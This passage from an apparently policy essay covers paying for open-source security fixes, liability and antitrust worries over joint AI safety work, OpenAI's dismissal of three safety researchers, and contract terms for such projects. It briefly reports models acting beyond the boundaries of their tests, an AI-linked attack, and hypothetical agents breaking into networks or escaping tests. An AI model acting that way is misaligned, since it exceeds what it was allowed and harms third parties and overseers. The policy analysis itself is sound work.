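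Some signatories have acted since the letter. Anthropic opened its access tiers and its free scans of open-source projects, and Microsoft's pilot with GitHub produced fixes. The letter probably deserves little credit for this, because these companies already had similar programmes. It has no reporting requirement, so outsiders can't easily check what the other signatories have done.

Project Glasswing was much more concrete, with its $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations. The donations should be compared with the work maintainers had to do, rather than with the credits, which were 25 times larger. If a maintainer needs eight hours to check and fix each report, at $100 an hour, the 5,087 reports sent by November represent about $4.1 million of work. The donations would almost have covered that if every dollar had gone to the maintainers who received the reports. Handling all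 37,966 candidates the same way would cost about $30 million. A donor that gives away $100 million in credits for finding bugs could afford to pay for this too, and should budget for it from the start.

In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, after the PHP emergency, Quintin (2026) argues that critical systems depend on a few volunteers working in their free time, and that corporations should contribute both money and people. The people may matter more than the money. A donation alone wouldn't have settled the PHP security team's long disagreement over a fix, but a paid engineer with the authority to decide might have.

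In *Securing Open-Source Software*, Schneier compares open source to national highways and wants a public institution to look after it. The comparison is good because nobody expects the heaviest road users to repair a bridge voluntarily. Germany already has a fund for looking after open source.

### When a record becomes evidence

Companies also hold back from joint work because they fear being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody answer a jailbreak report. This seems short-sighted, since a company that ignored a written warning will look worse in court than one that acted on it, though only if the warning comes to light.

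Developers have also tried to change the law. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, which its spokesperson called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI backed away from it after a public backlash.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Plaintiffs trying to prove that harm was foreseeable look for earlier warnings, and OpenAI had published several in its own technical report. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

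US aviation law has a partial solution. Lawyers suing for damages can't use the official accident investigators' report, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI incidents could protect a joint report while letting courts consider the logs and the company's failure to act on them. It shouldn't protect the harmful conduct itself, as SB 3444 seems to.

Antitrust law is the other worry. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed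 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

The suit is about the pace of development, which has little to do with most joint security work. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Agreements not to build something are a harder case. Some safety researchers want developers to promise not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. That might make everyone safer, but it would also restrict what competitors sell, so companies most need guidance on agreements of this kind.

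### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in the week of 1 October 2026. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

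OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules for handling information. It gave no specific reasons and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

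On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. OpenAI told Wang the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

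The two accounts conflict on whether there were clear rules. OpenAI refers to clear policies and established procedures, while the researchers write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules that applied in August, without revealing anything about the three people. For now, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced reasonable confidentiality or punished people for working closely with its auditors.

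Joint work becomes harder if staff can't tell what they may share. The researchers write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Both requests seem reasonable even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals.

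### Who pays under each remedy

| Remedy | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Member companies | Others free ride, or members favour the software they use |
| Public money | Taxpayers | Budgets are slow and can end after an election |
| Liability | Whoever the court holds responsible | Companies keep fewer records, and small ones can't pay |
| Insurance | Policyholders, through premiums | One attack can hit thousands of clients at once |
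| Purchasing rules | Suppliers, then their customers | Suppliers produce paperwork that nobody uses |
| Antitrust guidance | Almost nobody | It permits cooperation but doesn't fund it |
| Staff exchanges | Usually the home employer | Loyalties conflict, and rules on secrets are unclear |

Companies have been setting up pools quickly. Poireault counts at least five open-source security initiatives announced within about two months in 2026. The Linux Foundation launched one of them, Akrites, with seed money from Alpha-Omega. Akrites sends fixes back to each project on the maintainers' terms and takes over as "maintainer of last resort" when a critical package has no active maintainer. Athena, led by the security company Chainguard, reported early on that it had processed over 20,000 findings and shipped more than 2,000 patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY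 Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. Lightwell's stated mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers.

Akrites has the best design of the three for users who aren't anybody's customers. But having so many pools is also a problem. CX Today's *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers* makes this point about customers, and it applies even more to maintainers, who could receive the same bug report from five coalitions. The pools should at least agree on a single place to check for duplicates. The pools also tend to favour well-known software.

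*An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, 2024) examines two funders of open-source security, both of which stress how critical a project is. That is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it leaves out software like a contractor's old program that runs one town's pumps.

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government get defenders early access to new models, and pay for open-source security work and for tools that protect critical infrastructure. FAS's *Develop a Digital Technology Fund to secure and sustain open source software* recommends a permanent US fund. Europe has more experience with such funding. *Patching all security relevant open source software*, a proposal on an online forum, reports that one EU programme spent about €340 million on open source between 2018 and 2025, though not all of it went to security.

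In Varian's model, the best liability rule depends on whether security comes from total effort or the weakest link. Where total effort counts, the party that can prevent the failure most cheaply should pay for the harm to others, however careful it was. This fits a developer whose own agent breaks into a stranger's network, since the victim could do little about how the developer trained or contained it. In the weakest-link case, Varian finds that this kind of strict liability doesn't work in general. Courts should instead set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. That suits utilities and other operators, who could avoid liability by taking basic precautions. Unpaid maintainers should be exempt, because otherwise many would stop maintaining their software.

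Insurers could reward the same precautions with lower premiums, but insurance works badly when many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 utilities, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the utilities use the same vulnerable controller and fail together, the expected payout is still $10 million, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Governments may have to cover the extreme losses, and could require basic precautions in return.

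Purchasing rules let a large buyer raise standards for everyone. One common rule requires a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. Zorz reports that most open-source applications don't ship one despite US and EU mandates, and that the list wouldn't show whether anyone still maintains each component. A buyer could achieve more by requiring suppliers to fund the open-source projects they depend on.

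The best approach seems to be a mix of pooled funds for patches, public money for small operators, and strict liability for developers when their own agents cause harm. Antitrust guidance and staff exchanges cost little and would make these measures easier to carry out.

### What to put in writing

A joint project between a developer, a security company and a safety group should settle at least these terms before it starts:

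- The agreement should state who pays for people as well as for computing, and for how long. It should also say who pays if a test gets out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had seen its models act beyond the intended boundaries of their tests.
- Each party should be free to publish its conclusions after a fixed period, such as 90 days. The developer may remove working exploits and trade secrets, but the report should mention each removal, and a neutral person should settle disputes.
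- The parties should list which data outsiders may see, where they may keep it and when they must delete it. Each employee who deals with outsiders needs written permission that says what they may share, and a named person who can answer doubtful cases within a day.
- Finders, maintainers and the people who check reports should all get credit by name if they want it. Nobody should use another party's name in advertising without consent.
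- Any party may leave with, say, 60 days' notice, but it must first hand over unfixed vulnerabilities to someone who can deal with them. A funder that leaves should pay for work already under way, and a developer that ends access should let the outsiders finish and publish what they have begun.
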